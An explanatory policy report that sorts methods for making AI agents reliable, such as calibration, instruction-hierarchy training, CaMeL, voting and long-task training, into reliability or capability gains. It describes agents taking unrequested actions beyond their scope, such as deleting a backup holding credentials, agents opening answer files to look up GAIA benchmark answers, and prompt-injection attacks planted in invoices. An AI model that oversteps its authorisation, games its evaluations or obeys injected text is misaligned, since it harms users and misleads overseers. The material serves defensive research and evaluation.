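Calibrated confidence can raise task success indirectly. Damani and colleagues had the model answer each question several times and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. This was more accurate than a simple majority vote, and Wu and colleagues also found an improvement. Voting doesn't change the model's parameters, but the system answers more questions correctly, so a project that combines calibration with voting has a capability gain to declare. Voting also requires extra computation on every question.

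The reward formula transfers easily, since two groups have applied it to different models and it does not depend on a model's size or the subject matter. It therefore becomes part of the method for training future models, though the evidence so far indicates that it makes them more honest, not more skilled. Developers might also use calibrated confidence in place of correct answers when training on unlabeled questions. That would be a separate project, and the case for classifying it as capability research would be much stronger.

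Calibration training on the 20,000 questions would take roughly 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations for a model with 7 billion weights, around a fortieth of the 10²² at which oversight begins in the two later drafts. This estimate assumes 32 answers to each question, five passes through the set, and 1,500 tokens (word fragments) per answer, including the documents, for a total of 4.8 billion tokens. Generating a token and training on it takes roughly 8 operations per weight. A model that uses a trillion weights for every token would need almost 4 × 10²² operations, which would limit the team to approved techniques under the MIRI agreement. The numbers of answers and passes are guesses, so these figures could easily be off by a factor of ten.

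### Estimating confidence without changing the model

A team can instead leave the model unchanged and train a separate estimator to predict whether its answers are right. In Damani and colleagues' comparison, the classifier is a second language model of the same size that reads the question and answer. The linear probe is much simpler and learns one weight for each number in the model's final layer. Neither estimator changes the model's answers, so accuracy stays at 63.0%.

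The classifier came close to RLCR on familiar questions, but it requires training and running two large models. For the probe, the original model only has to read each training example once, which takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ operations on the assumptions above, or about 1/600 of what RLCR needs. But the probe performed worse. Its Brier score of 0.24 is no better than the score from always stating the average success rate, and it was poorly calibrated on unfamiliar datasets.

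Some confidence signals need no fitting, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. *CalibraRL* (2026) uses their average as a stand-in for confidence when a model answers from supplied documents. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA test, a right answer outranked a wrong one on this signal 72% of the time, compared with 69% for RLCR's stated confidence and 50% for chance. The probabilities were far too high to use as estimates of accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.36. A team that only wants to rank entries for checking might therefore need no training, at least on familiar material. On the six other datasets, the figure for word probabilities fell to 60%, while RLCR's was 68%.

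An estimator fitted to one model does not transfer directly to the next, because it has learned the first model's mistakes. The team must collect new marked answers and refit it. The method can be reused, but the old estimator does not help train a new model.

### Confidence over a whole agent run

These results come from single questions, but an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone sees its output. An estimator that is accurate for each step can still be wrong about the whole run. Multiplying the step confidences, as in the earlier 500-step example, gives the run's chance of success only if errors are independent and uncorrected. An agent can recover by retrying a failed tool call or changing its plan, so its true chance could be much higher than that product. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats calibration of steps and calibration of runs as different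 targets. It also warns that output length, which varies widely between runs, distorts a common measure of how well confidence scores rank correct outputs above incorrect ones.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates an agent's confidence from the word probabilities at every step, whereas existing methods typically use only the final action. An agent might be unsure which supplier sent an invoice but sure of its last keystroke, so only the earlier step would show the doubt. Such an estimator works from the record of a finished run and does not have to alter the agent.

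Data for ranking these methods have been slow to appear. According to *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), no earlier work had systematically compared the main families of confidence estimates under matched conditions across a range of agents and datasets. A team that cites question-answering results for an agent project should therefore have to show that the improvement holds over whole runs.

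### Adding knowledge, search or reasoning

Other methods reduce errors by making the model right more often. A developer can add facts through further training, connect the model to a search engine, or train it to reason for longer. In each case a hallucination disappears because the system now has the answer, so peak task success rises along with reliability.

Search helps most with missing facts. Kalai and colleagues accept the evidence that it reduces hallucination, but point out that accuracy-only grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. Search also does little for a model that miscounts letters. Further training on new facts can increase hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which hallucinations first fell and then rose as training continued.

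Reasoning can correct errors of method, as in the DEEPSEEK example, and it may also improve abstention. In OpenAI's *introducing simpleqa* (2024), the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than their non-reasoning counterparts, possibly because they used the extra thinking to notice what they did not know. But reasoning alone does not guarantee fewer false statements. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, where models analysed the causes of safety incidents, the reasoning model o3 hallucinated in 61% of cases, against 32% for GPT-4o and 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

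The table gives the usual answers to the four questions. A particular project may differ.

| Method | Changes weights? | Raises peak task success? | Carries over to new models? | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking benchmarks with a confidence target | No | No | Yes, if developers train towards the benchmark | Almost none |
| Instructing a model to abstain when unsure | No | No | The wording does, but its effect needs retesting | Almost none |
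| Training a model to abstain | Yes | No, and may lower it | Yes, as a reward formula | A post-training run |
| Training a model to state honest confidence | Yes | Not directly, but weighted voting can | Yes, as a reward formula | A post-training run |
| Fitting an estimator to an unchanged model | No | Not directly, but weighted voting might | No, it needs refitting | From very little to a second full model |
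| Connecting a search tool | Not necessarily | Yes, where facts were missing | The tool does | Extra work on each task |
| Training a model to reason for longer | Yes | Yes | Yes | A post-training run and longer answers |
| Training on more facts | Yes | Yes, for those facts | The data does | Up to a full pretraining run |

Whether a project raises peak task success can depend on the comparison. RLCR raised the base model's accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 62.1%, but ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions reached 63.0%, so the gain came from the reward for right answers and not from the calibration term. A team could therefore describe the whole run as calibration research and obtain a much more capable model. A reviewer who compared the result only with the base model would wrongly attribute the gain to the calibration method. The reviewer should ask for a control run that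 is identical except for the calibration term. If the team started from a base model during a halt, the control run would also need to be permitted.

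## Identifying what methods for instruction following and long tasks change

An agent that is honest about its confidence can still do something nobody asked for. An invoice agent might pay a bill that the bookkeeper only wanted recorded, obey an instruction that a stranger put in the paperwork, or make a mistake somewhere in a job of several hundred steps. The answers to the four questions about weights, peak task success, new models and computing differ greatly among the methods developers use against these failures.

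### Training a model to rank instructions

An agent takes instructions from several sources. The company behind the model sets general rules, the application's developer adds more, and the user makes a request. Documents the agent reads may also contain instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates instruction following, which is doing what an instruction asks, from instruction hierarchy, which determines which instruction prevails when two conflict. Wallace and colleagues formalised the hierarchy in 2024, and OpenAI now ranks system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and tool outputs.

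*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule as a way of narrowing down the set of all possible responses. Going from the highest-ranked source to the lowest, the rule keeps only the remaining responses that satisfy each source's instructions. If a source's instructions would leave no response, the rule ignores them. Suppose the developer forbids any change to suppliers' bank details, the user asks the agent to enter 40 invoices, and one invoice contains a request to change an account number. No response satisfies both the developer's instruction and that request, so the agent enters the invoice and ignores the request.

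OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5-Mini to apply this rule by reinforcement learning. Each training task has a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and an empty slot for a conflicting message from a lower-ranked source. A short Python program grades GPT-5-Mini's response. A separate model fills the slot by drafting a message, trying it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and using the grade to revise it, within a fixed number of attempts. GPT-5-Mini then answers the final message several times, and training adjusts its weights to make the answers that passed more likely.

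The tasks are deliberately easy, so the model's reward depends on ranking instructions correctly, not on solving hard problems. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model loses reward if it refuses them. When the researchers trained a model without those tasks, its average score on tests of needless refusal was 0.83 instead of 0.95.

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
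|---|---|---|
| Conflicts resolved correctly, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe responses | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Success rate of paid human testers trying to break the ranking | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 83% | 83% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 93% | 94% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The training improved the model's ranking of instructions and left science and mathematics scores unchanged, but slightly lowered chat quality. That is close to a pure reliability gain, although the evidence covers one model and comes from its developer. The gain also extended to conflicts unlike those in training. The rate of correct handling rose from 84% to 95% for conflicts between system and user messages and stayed at 86% for conflicts between system and developer messages.

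To keep general ability from slipping, the researchers mixed in a small set of capability-focused tasks, such as tool use and writing, but they don't say how small. This matters to a reviewer because a team could enlarge that set and still describe the whole run as instruction-hierarchy training. An application should therefore list the full mix of tasks, and the control run should include the same capability tasks without the ranking tasks.

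Other teams build the conflicts differently. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) had a model rewrite half of the user prompts to contradict the system prompts, then trained a model to work out how the instructions relate before carrying them out. Guo and colleagues object that this data contains more tasks that are hard in themselves. A model can earn reward on such tasks by getting better at complicated instructions, which is a gain in capability. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) avoids hard tasks by treating the high-ranking instruction as a function and the low-ranking one as its input. For example, if the system message asks for a translation and the user's text asks for a poem, the model should translate the request for a poem. A program can check such answers, and the paper reports that training on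 these artificial samples significantly improves how models rank instructions in real use.

Instruction ranking therefore changes a model's weights, barely affects its peak task success, and carries over easily to other models. OpenAI has released the tasks and graders, so any developer with a trainable model can reuse them. The method needs a post-training run that uses more compute than usual, because the attacking model tries several messages for each training example.

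Good scores on ranking tests are weaker evidence about agents than about chatbots. *IH-Benchmark* notes that the tool-use tasks in an earlier test, IHEval, supply pre-written tool calls, so the model never chooses an action in an environment that changes in response.

### Training an agent to stay within its scope

An agent can satisfy every instruction and still exceed its authority. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user casually asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. Only two are junk and should be deleted, but an overeager agent might also delete an old backup that holds credentials. It would still have cleaned up the folder as asked, and the example involves no harmful request or attacker.

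The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a study of unrequested actions that covered 500 scenarios, four agent products and six models in roughly 7,500 runs. When the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never took unrequested actions. Without that statement, it took them in 17.1% of cases. The survey suggests that the agent was matching a declaration of scope instead of inferring the limits from the task. Products that ask the user before continuing had substantially lower rates than permissive ones, so a firm can reduce the problem without changing the model's weights if someone is available to answer. *Overeager Coding Agents* found that rates also differed by up to 15.9 percentage points between models inside the same product.

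*ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) measures scope adherence and capability separately. Each of its 30 security-testing tasks has an objective that the agent can reach only by leaving the permitted area. One version of each task states no limits and measures whether the agent succeeds, which indicates capability. The other version states the limits and measures whether the agent respects them. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 10 points on capability and by 35.6 points on scope adherence. The benchmark is too small to establish how the two relate in general, since 10 points on 30 tasks is only three tasks. Caldwell and Harley still call scope adherence "the actual barrier to deployment" in their field. If they are right, training that improves it would be a clear example of a gain that enables deployment.

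A developer could use the same paired design to train agents to stay within scope. The training would reward agents that stop and report that they cannot reach the objective within the limits, and give no reward to agents that exceed the limits to reach it. Better-behaved agents would complete fewer objectives on these tasks, so a reviewer who looked only at completed objectives would see a decline.

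Grading is harder than in instruction ranking. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) notes that two runs can end in the same harmless result even if only one stayed within the user's authorisation, so the grader has to examine each action. This usually requires a model as judge, which an agent may learn to exploit during training. If every training prompt also spells out the scope, the agent may learn to look for that sentence, and Claude Code's 17.1% suggests what happens when it is missing. Scope training changes the model's weights, should not raise peak task success, and can be transferred as a set of tasks and rewards. It takes more compute than training on single replies because each example is a whole agent run.

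### Separating commands from untrusted data

An agent that reads email or invoices processes text from strangers, some of which may contain instructions aimed at the agent. Developers can train the model to give tool outputs the lowest priority, but trained-in defences have often failed against determined testing. They can instead design the system so that outside text cannot direct the agent's actions, however the model interprets it.

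The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, attributes to Google DeepMind. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split an agent into two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) expands the name as "Capabilities for Machine Learning". Here "capability" is a computer security term for a tag on a piece of data that records where the data came from and who may read it. This meaning is unrelated to the capability that a halt would restrict.

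CaMeL handles a request in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls. It never sees the documents.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step requires reading a document, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools and can only return a value, such as the amount due.
3. The interpreter stores each value with its tags, out of the planning model's sight.
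4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. A firm might forbid payments to any account number that came from an email.

CaMeL writes the program before any model reads the invoice, so a hidden order in the invoice to pay someone else cannot add a payment. The invoice could still mislead the model that reads it into returning a wrong amount, and a wrong value can also determine which of the program's pre-written branches runs.

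Agents with this protection complete fewer tasks, but estimates of the reduction vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as performing tasks about as well as an undefended agent, but later tests by other groups are less favourable. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents with and without CaMeL on 112 professional tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark, using five models. CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, or about 24 tasks. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points, or about 15 tasks.

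*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as banking and travel. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. Undefended agents tested by Peters-Gill and colleagues completed about 69 of the same tasks on average. The two groups may have used different models, so the 40-task difference is only a rough guide.

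Part of the spread comes from differences in setup. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's security policies, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching them on halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completes. CaMeL's planning model also needs a description of the format of tool outputs, because it has to write code for outputs it has never seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add such descriptions to both of their benchmarks before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

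Using a computer through its screen is harder still, because the planner must prepare for every window that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to such agents. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models, but smaller open models improved by up to 19%, probably because the programs gave them a structure they could not produce on their own. A security measure can therefore raise peak task success in weaker models, so a reviewer should test it on more than one model.

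CaMeL's guarantee also weakens when agents work in teams, because text that one agent treats as untrusted can reach the next agent as part of its instructions. When every agent ran CaMeL separately, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that 0.2% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 12.9% for undefended agents. They then passed outside data between agents through a separate channel that the planning models cannot read, and no attack succeeded. This lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points. Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking of data even within a single agent, and built an alternative with machine-checked proofs. On banking tasks, it completed about as many as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

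CaMeL changes no weights, so the treaty draft's clause on frontier methods does not cover it. It needs no training, only extra model calls for each task. It transfers fully to new models, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its drawbacks tend to shrink as models improve. A firm that rejects CaMeL today because it makes agents fail too many tasks could find it worth using with the next generation of models, even without further research on it.

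### Splitting, voting and checking

Scaffolds can also deal with ordinary mistakes. Suppose the firm runs its invoice agent repeatedly on each entry and accepts an answer once it leads every other answer by k votes. If p is the chance that a single run is right, and one wrong answer competes with the right one, the chance of accepting the right answer is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

An agent that gets 38 of 40 invoices right has p = 0.95. With k = 2, the chance that an entry is right rises to 99.7%, and the expected number of errors across the 40 invoices falls from 2 to about 0.1. The firm pays for about 88 runs instead of 40.

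The formula assumes that each run makes its mistakes independently. If the two errors always fall among the same four doubtful invoices, the agent is right half the time on those four, and at p = 0.5 the formula gives 0.5 for every k, so voting doesn't help. It would be better to train the agent to flag the four entries.

Voting works best when a job consists of many small steps that the agent nearly always gets right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, gave each move to a fresh copy of the model, along with the current position, the previous move and the strategy for solving the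 puzzle. At least three copies voted on each move, and MAKER accepted the first answer to lead by three votes.

If every move has the same chance of being right, the chance of a perfect solution is the chance of winning one vote, raised to the power 1,048,575:

| Errors per step | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically 0 | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
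| 1 in 100 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 34% | 98.9% |

Raising the required vote margin by one can turn near-certain failure into likely success. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step. A weaker model also needs only a slightly larger margin, so a cheap model can be enough.

MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. The model's error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for answers of normal length but about 1 in 10 for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens, by which point it had usually become confused. MAKER therefore discarded answers that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, and asked the model again. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

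A lead of three needs about three calls per move, or 3.15 million in total. If each call reads 700 tokens and writes 400, the run uses about 3.5 billion tokens. At the prices Meyerson and colleagues list for the open model gpt-oss-20B, that would cost about $360. OpenAI's list price for gpt-4.1-mini was eight times higher, so the actual run probably cost around $3,000. The token counts are guesses, but the order of magnitude should be right.

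The model's errors were close enough to independent for MAKER's voting to work. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 random moves, the model got no move wrong both times. Some moves in the full run were still hard to settle, and one took 18 votes. If the model had favoured a wrong answer on even one move, the whole solution would have failed. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) compares MAKER's voting to error correction and excludes debates between agents from its own analysis, because an agent in a debate can be persuasive but wrong. If agents conferred before voting, their votes would no longer be independent.

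The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and a few lines of ordinary code solve the same puzzle. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), from Cognizant, whose lab led the work, describes it as flawless execution of a known plan. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the agents vote on how to split up multiplication problems as well as on the answers. The agents solved every five-digit problem and 95% of six-digit ones.

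Voting improves only reliability if capability is measured by individual steps, but it can add a new capability if the measure is finished tasks. Cognizant reports that single reasoning models fail completely at the Towers of Hanoi beyond about eight disks, which takes 255 moves. With voting, a small model solved 20 disks, although it could not make any individual move that it couldn't make before. A drafter who defines capability by task success therefore needs to specify how large a task is.

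Meyerson and colleagues expect safety benefits, since small models that each see only one step are easier to isolate and audit. They also call their approach "an alternative path to realizing the benefits of superintelligence". A reviewer applying the MIRI agreement would probably pay more attention to that claim than to the puzzle.

When answers are too varied to vote on, an agent can use a checker instead. If an agent makes an error in 1 step out of 100, and a checker catches nine out of ten errors and makes the agent retry, about 1 error in 1,000 steps remains. At that rate, the 500-step plan discussed earlier would probably succeed instead of almost certainly failing. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold that turns a task's requirements into a list of conditions and checks them round by round. For web and data work, it marks progress as complete only when evidence from different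 interfaces agrees. The paper argues that both the scaffold and the model limit performance on long tasks. If that is right, a restriction that covers only changes to weights would leave out a large share of the possible gains.

### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

A developer can also use reinforcement learning to train the model to finish long tasks. *T1* (2026) did this with a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on Linux command-line tasks, such as finding and fixing the faulty change among hundreds of software revisions. The reward was based on running the agent's work, not on a model's assessment of it.

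The main difficulty is that models rarely succeed at long tasks at first, so most attempts earn no reward and give the model little to learn from. *KLong* (2026) raises the time limit in stages, partly because a full task can take more than 12 hours. *SPROUT* (2026) saves a snapshot of the agent's files and memory after each turn, so that new attempts can branch from a promising point instead of starting again. When used to train Qwen3.8-27B, SPROUT beat a standard method by 13.9 points on three benchmarks of long coding tasks and cut the time per training step by 39.5%. A reviewer could apply the treaty draft's efficiency clause on the basis of the time saving alone.

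It is hard to tell how much of such a gain is reliability. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) trained a model on recordings of another model's work rather than by reinforcement learning, but it counted successes task by task. After training on the shortest recordings, the model solved 24 tasks at least once in eight attempts, and 15 of those only once or twice. Longer recordings mostly made these fragile successes repeatable, but they also made some tasks solvable for the first time, and successful runs on those tasks took 20 to 33 rounds of trial and adjustment.

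Eight attempts are too few to be sure that a model is solving a task for the first time. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt fails all eight 43% of the time, so the model could probably already solve some of the seemingly new tasks occasionally.

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction further because it works by amplifying rare successes. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a task from 1 in 100 attempts to 90 in 100. Its capability has increased if measured by average performance, but not if measured by best performance, because the model could already solve the task. For the user, this training turns a useless agent into a useful one. The same training run may also add skills the model never had.

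The training can also take a lot of compute. Suppose a run uses 1,000 tasks with 16 attempts each, ten passes through the set and 100,000 tokens per attempt. At 8 operations per weight per token, as in the earlier estimate for calibration training, a 27-billion-weight model would need about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the 10²² at which oversight begins. A model that uses a trillion weights for every token would need about 1.3 × 10²³, which is above the limit on post-training in both later drafts. These estimates could be off by a factor of ten, but they suggest that compute limits would restrict this work at the largest developers first and leave most academic teams subject only to the research definition.

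| Method | Changes weights? | Raises peak task success? | Carries over to new models? | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to rank instructions | Yes | Hardly, in OpenAI's test | Yes, as tasks and graders | A post-training run plus an attacking model |
| Training to stay within scope | Yes | No, and may lower completion | Yes, as tasks and rewards | A post-training run on whole agent runs |
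| Asking the user before continuing | No | No | Yes | Almost none, but takes a person's time |
| Separating commands from data (CaMeL) | No | Usually lowers it, but can raise it in weaker models | Yes, at a cost that tends to fall | Extra calls on each task |
| Splitting and voting | No | Yes for whole tasks, no for single steps | Yes | At least k calls per step |
| Checking and retrying | No | Yes for whole tasks | Yes, if the checks are general | Extra calls on each task |
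| Reinforcement learning on long tasks | Yes | Yes | The tasks, graders and software do | A large post-training run |

Instruction ranking and long-task training reward different things. Guo and colleagues reward correct ranking on tasks that are easy by design, so the training does little to encourage other skills. *T1* rewards finished work on difficult tasks, which encourages any skill that helps. The two methods may look alike on an application form, since both use reinforcement learning with programs as graders and both make agents more dependable. A reviewer should therefore ask for the tasks and the grading code.

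## Testing whether a gain is reliability or general capability

Tasks and grading code show what a training run rewards, but not what the system gained from it. A run meant to make an agent dependable can also teach it new skills. To tell these gains apart, a reviewer needs measures of reliability that do not automatically rise with task success, and a separate measure of general capability. A Princeton group has built a set of such reliability measures, and a 2024 study of safety benchmarks offers a way to build the capability measure.

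### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They use "safety" narrowly, to mean how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how much harm results. Twelve metrics cover the four parts, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Part | Metric | How the group computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
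| Consistency | Action mix | 1 minus the average difference between runs in the types of action they use |
| Consistency | Action order | 1 minus the average share of actions that would have to change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | Falls from 1 towards 0 as cost, time and tool calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy and capped at 1 |
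| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompts | The same ratio when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus expected calibration error |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a successful task has higher stated confidence than a failed one; 0.5 is chance |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
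| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, counting only tasks that have one |

Two agents with the same average accuracy can differ in outcome consistency. An invoice agent that gets the same 38 of 40 entries right on every run scores 1 for consistency. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each entry right has the same average accuracy but scores (2 × 0.95 − 1)² = 0.81. A bookkeeper can learn which two entries to check with the first agent, but has to check every entry with the second.

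The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and uses only the Brier metric for predictability. The group reports safety separately because an average would hide rare disasters. Even the separate score can look reassuring, since an agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.98 on safety.

The group used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the remaining 26.

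The preprint covered 14 models, and the final conference version covers 15, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted every task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where the developer allowed it. The group also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the format of tool outputs. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

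### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors in the paper's final version. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a post by causaLens, which sells agents, uses the preprint's results for 14 models to estimate yearly gains on GAIA of about 0.21 for accuracy and 0.03 for reliability.

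That sevenfold difference probably overstates the gap, because the reliability scale leaves much less room for improvement than accuracy does. Even the weakest agent scores 0.69 for reliability, and every agent scores at least 0.84 on robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score. Still, the different parts of reliability did not improve together. Calibration got noticeably better in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA did not, and in some of the newest models it got worse. The most accurate agent in the tracker has a discrimination score of 0.54, close to guessing, so its confidence is a poor guide to which tasks it got wrong.

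Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so they vary more from run to run. Their formula may also contribute, since it scores an agent that always fails as highly as one that always succeeds. The weakest agent in the tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than that of ten more accurate agents. A reviewer should therefore read a consistency score alongside accuracy, especially if researchers claim to have made a weak model dependable.

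The findings stop at the models of mid-2026. They also come from one scaffold per benchmark, and another scaffold could produce a different profile.

### Criticism and corrections

A reviewer on PREreview, a platform for public reviews of preprints, recommended the paper but questioned how the group measures and combines the twelve metrics. Equal weights may not suit any particular firm, since a bank cares far more about harmful errors than about fluctuating costs. If consistent models also tend to be well calibrated, the overall score counts the same strength twice. The reviewer also objected to asking agents how confident they are, because the wording of the question can influence their answers, and to using an AI model to judge the harm done by other AI models.

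The group defends self-reported confidence because ordinary users of frontier models cannot see the models' internal signals. A developer seeking permission for a project can usually inspect the model, so that defence does not apply. A reviewer can ask for the word probabilities or the results of a separate estimator as well as self-reported confidence.

Readers pointed out that the preprint also had a mistake in its formula for outcome consistency. The old formula gave 0 to any task on which the five runs did not all agree. The corrected formula gives (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 to a task on which the agent succeeded four times out of five. The group's earlier outcome consistency figure of 30% to 75% comes from the old formula. The tracker now shows 0.55 to 0.87.

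The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but in five runs it will often succeed only once or as many as four times by chance, and its expected score is 0.2. The expected excess is generally 4p(1 − p) divided by the number of runs. A team that measured its old model with 20 runs and its new one with five would find a gain in consistency even if nothing had changed.

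Faulty benchmarks can distort reliability scores too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that an agent that solves a task and says so confidently will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Removing the faulty tasks from τ-bench improved predictability for almost every agent.

On GAIA, by contrast, agents could find the answers. The correct answer was in a file that the agent could open, a folder name revealed which benchmark it was taking, and some agents opened online copies of the answer list. The group has since closed these routes. A reviewer should require the full logs of any test, because an agent that learns to look up answers would appear more capable.

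The twelve metrics also leave out deliberate attacks. Instruction ranking and CaMeL are mainly meant to resist such attacks, so a reviewer would need attack tests as well to see most of their benefit.

### Separating new skills from steadier ones

A rise in average success can mean that an agent solves new tasks or that it succeeds more often on tasks it could already solve. Running each task several times can distinguish these cases. Researchers use pass@k for the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k for the share that it solves in all k attempts.

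Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks. It always solves 40, solves another 40 half the time, and never solves the remaining 20. One project raises its success rate on the middle 40 from 50% to 90%. Another leaves that rate unchanged but teaches the agent to solve ten of the last 20 every time. The figures below are the expected results.

| Measure | Before | After the steadying project | After the new-skill project |
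|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Solved at least once in five attempts | 79% | 80% | 89% |
| Solved in all five attempts | 41% | 64% | 51% |
| Outcome consistency over many runs | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Average success rises more in the steadying project, so a reviewer who saw only the averages would mistakenly restrict that project, which adds almost nothing to what the agent can do at its best. The new-skill project leaves outcome consistency unchanged, because tasks that the agent always fails and tasks that it always solves both count as consistent.

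The method is less clear when successes are rare. As with the eight attempts discussed earlier, a skill that seems new may be one the agent already had but rarely used successfully. Running more attempts reduces this problem, but the drafter still has to decide whether turning a rare success into a routine one counts as new capability.

### Correlating a safety measure with capability

A project may improve abilities that its own benchmark doesn't measure. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika call such side effects capabilities externalities. As with pollution, the harm from advancing general ability falls on people outside the project. They argue that safety research should improve safety relative to capabilities. On that view, making a model safer only by making it more capable in general does not improve the balance, since whoever trains the next model would have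 got the same improvement anyway.

Even measuring reliability may have this effect. Rabanser and colleagues describe it as a basis for accelerating model development, because developers need to know where agents fail in order to build more capable ones.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, turned the idea into a test that works across many models:

1. Collect each model's results on a range of capability benchmarks, such as general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.
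2. Put the benchmarks on a common scale and combine them into one number per model, giving each benchmark the weight that best captures how the models differ overall. (Statisticians call this the first principal component.) The result is a general capability score.
3. Rank the models by that score and by a safety measure, then calculate the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

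If the correlation is high, the safety measure mostly tracks capability, and a developer could present ordinary progress as safety progress, which is the practice the title refers to.

The study found that many popular safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability. These include TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and the Brier score. Calibration error correlated only weakly. Among robustness tests, scores on older text benchmarks with tricky or altered inputs rose with capability, but resistance to deliberate attacks, such as prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, generally did not.

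These results are from 2024 and cover models that answered questions rather than acting as agents. Princeton's data allow a rough check on agents. The correlations below come from ranking the tracker's 15 agents by accuracy and by each metric.

| Metric | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brier | 0.90 |
| Overall reliability | 0.88 |
| Calibration | 0.85 |
| Compliance | 0.84 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.57 |
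| Discrimination | 0.42 |
| Action order | 0.19 |
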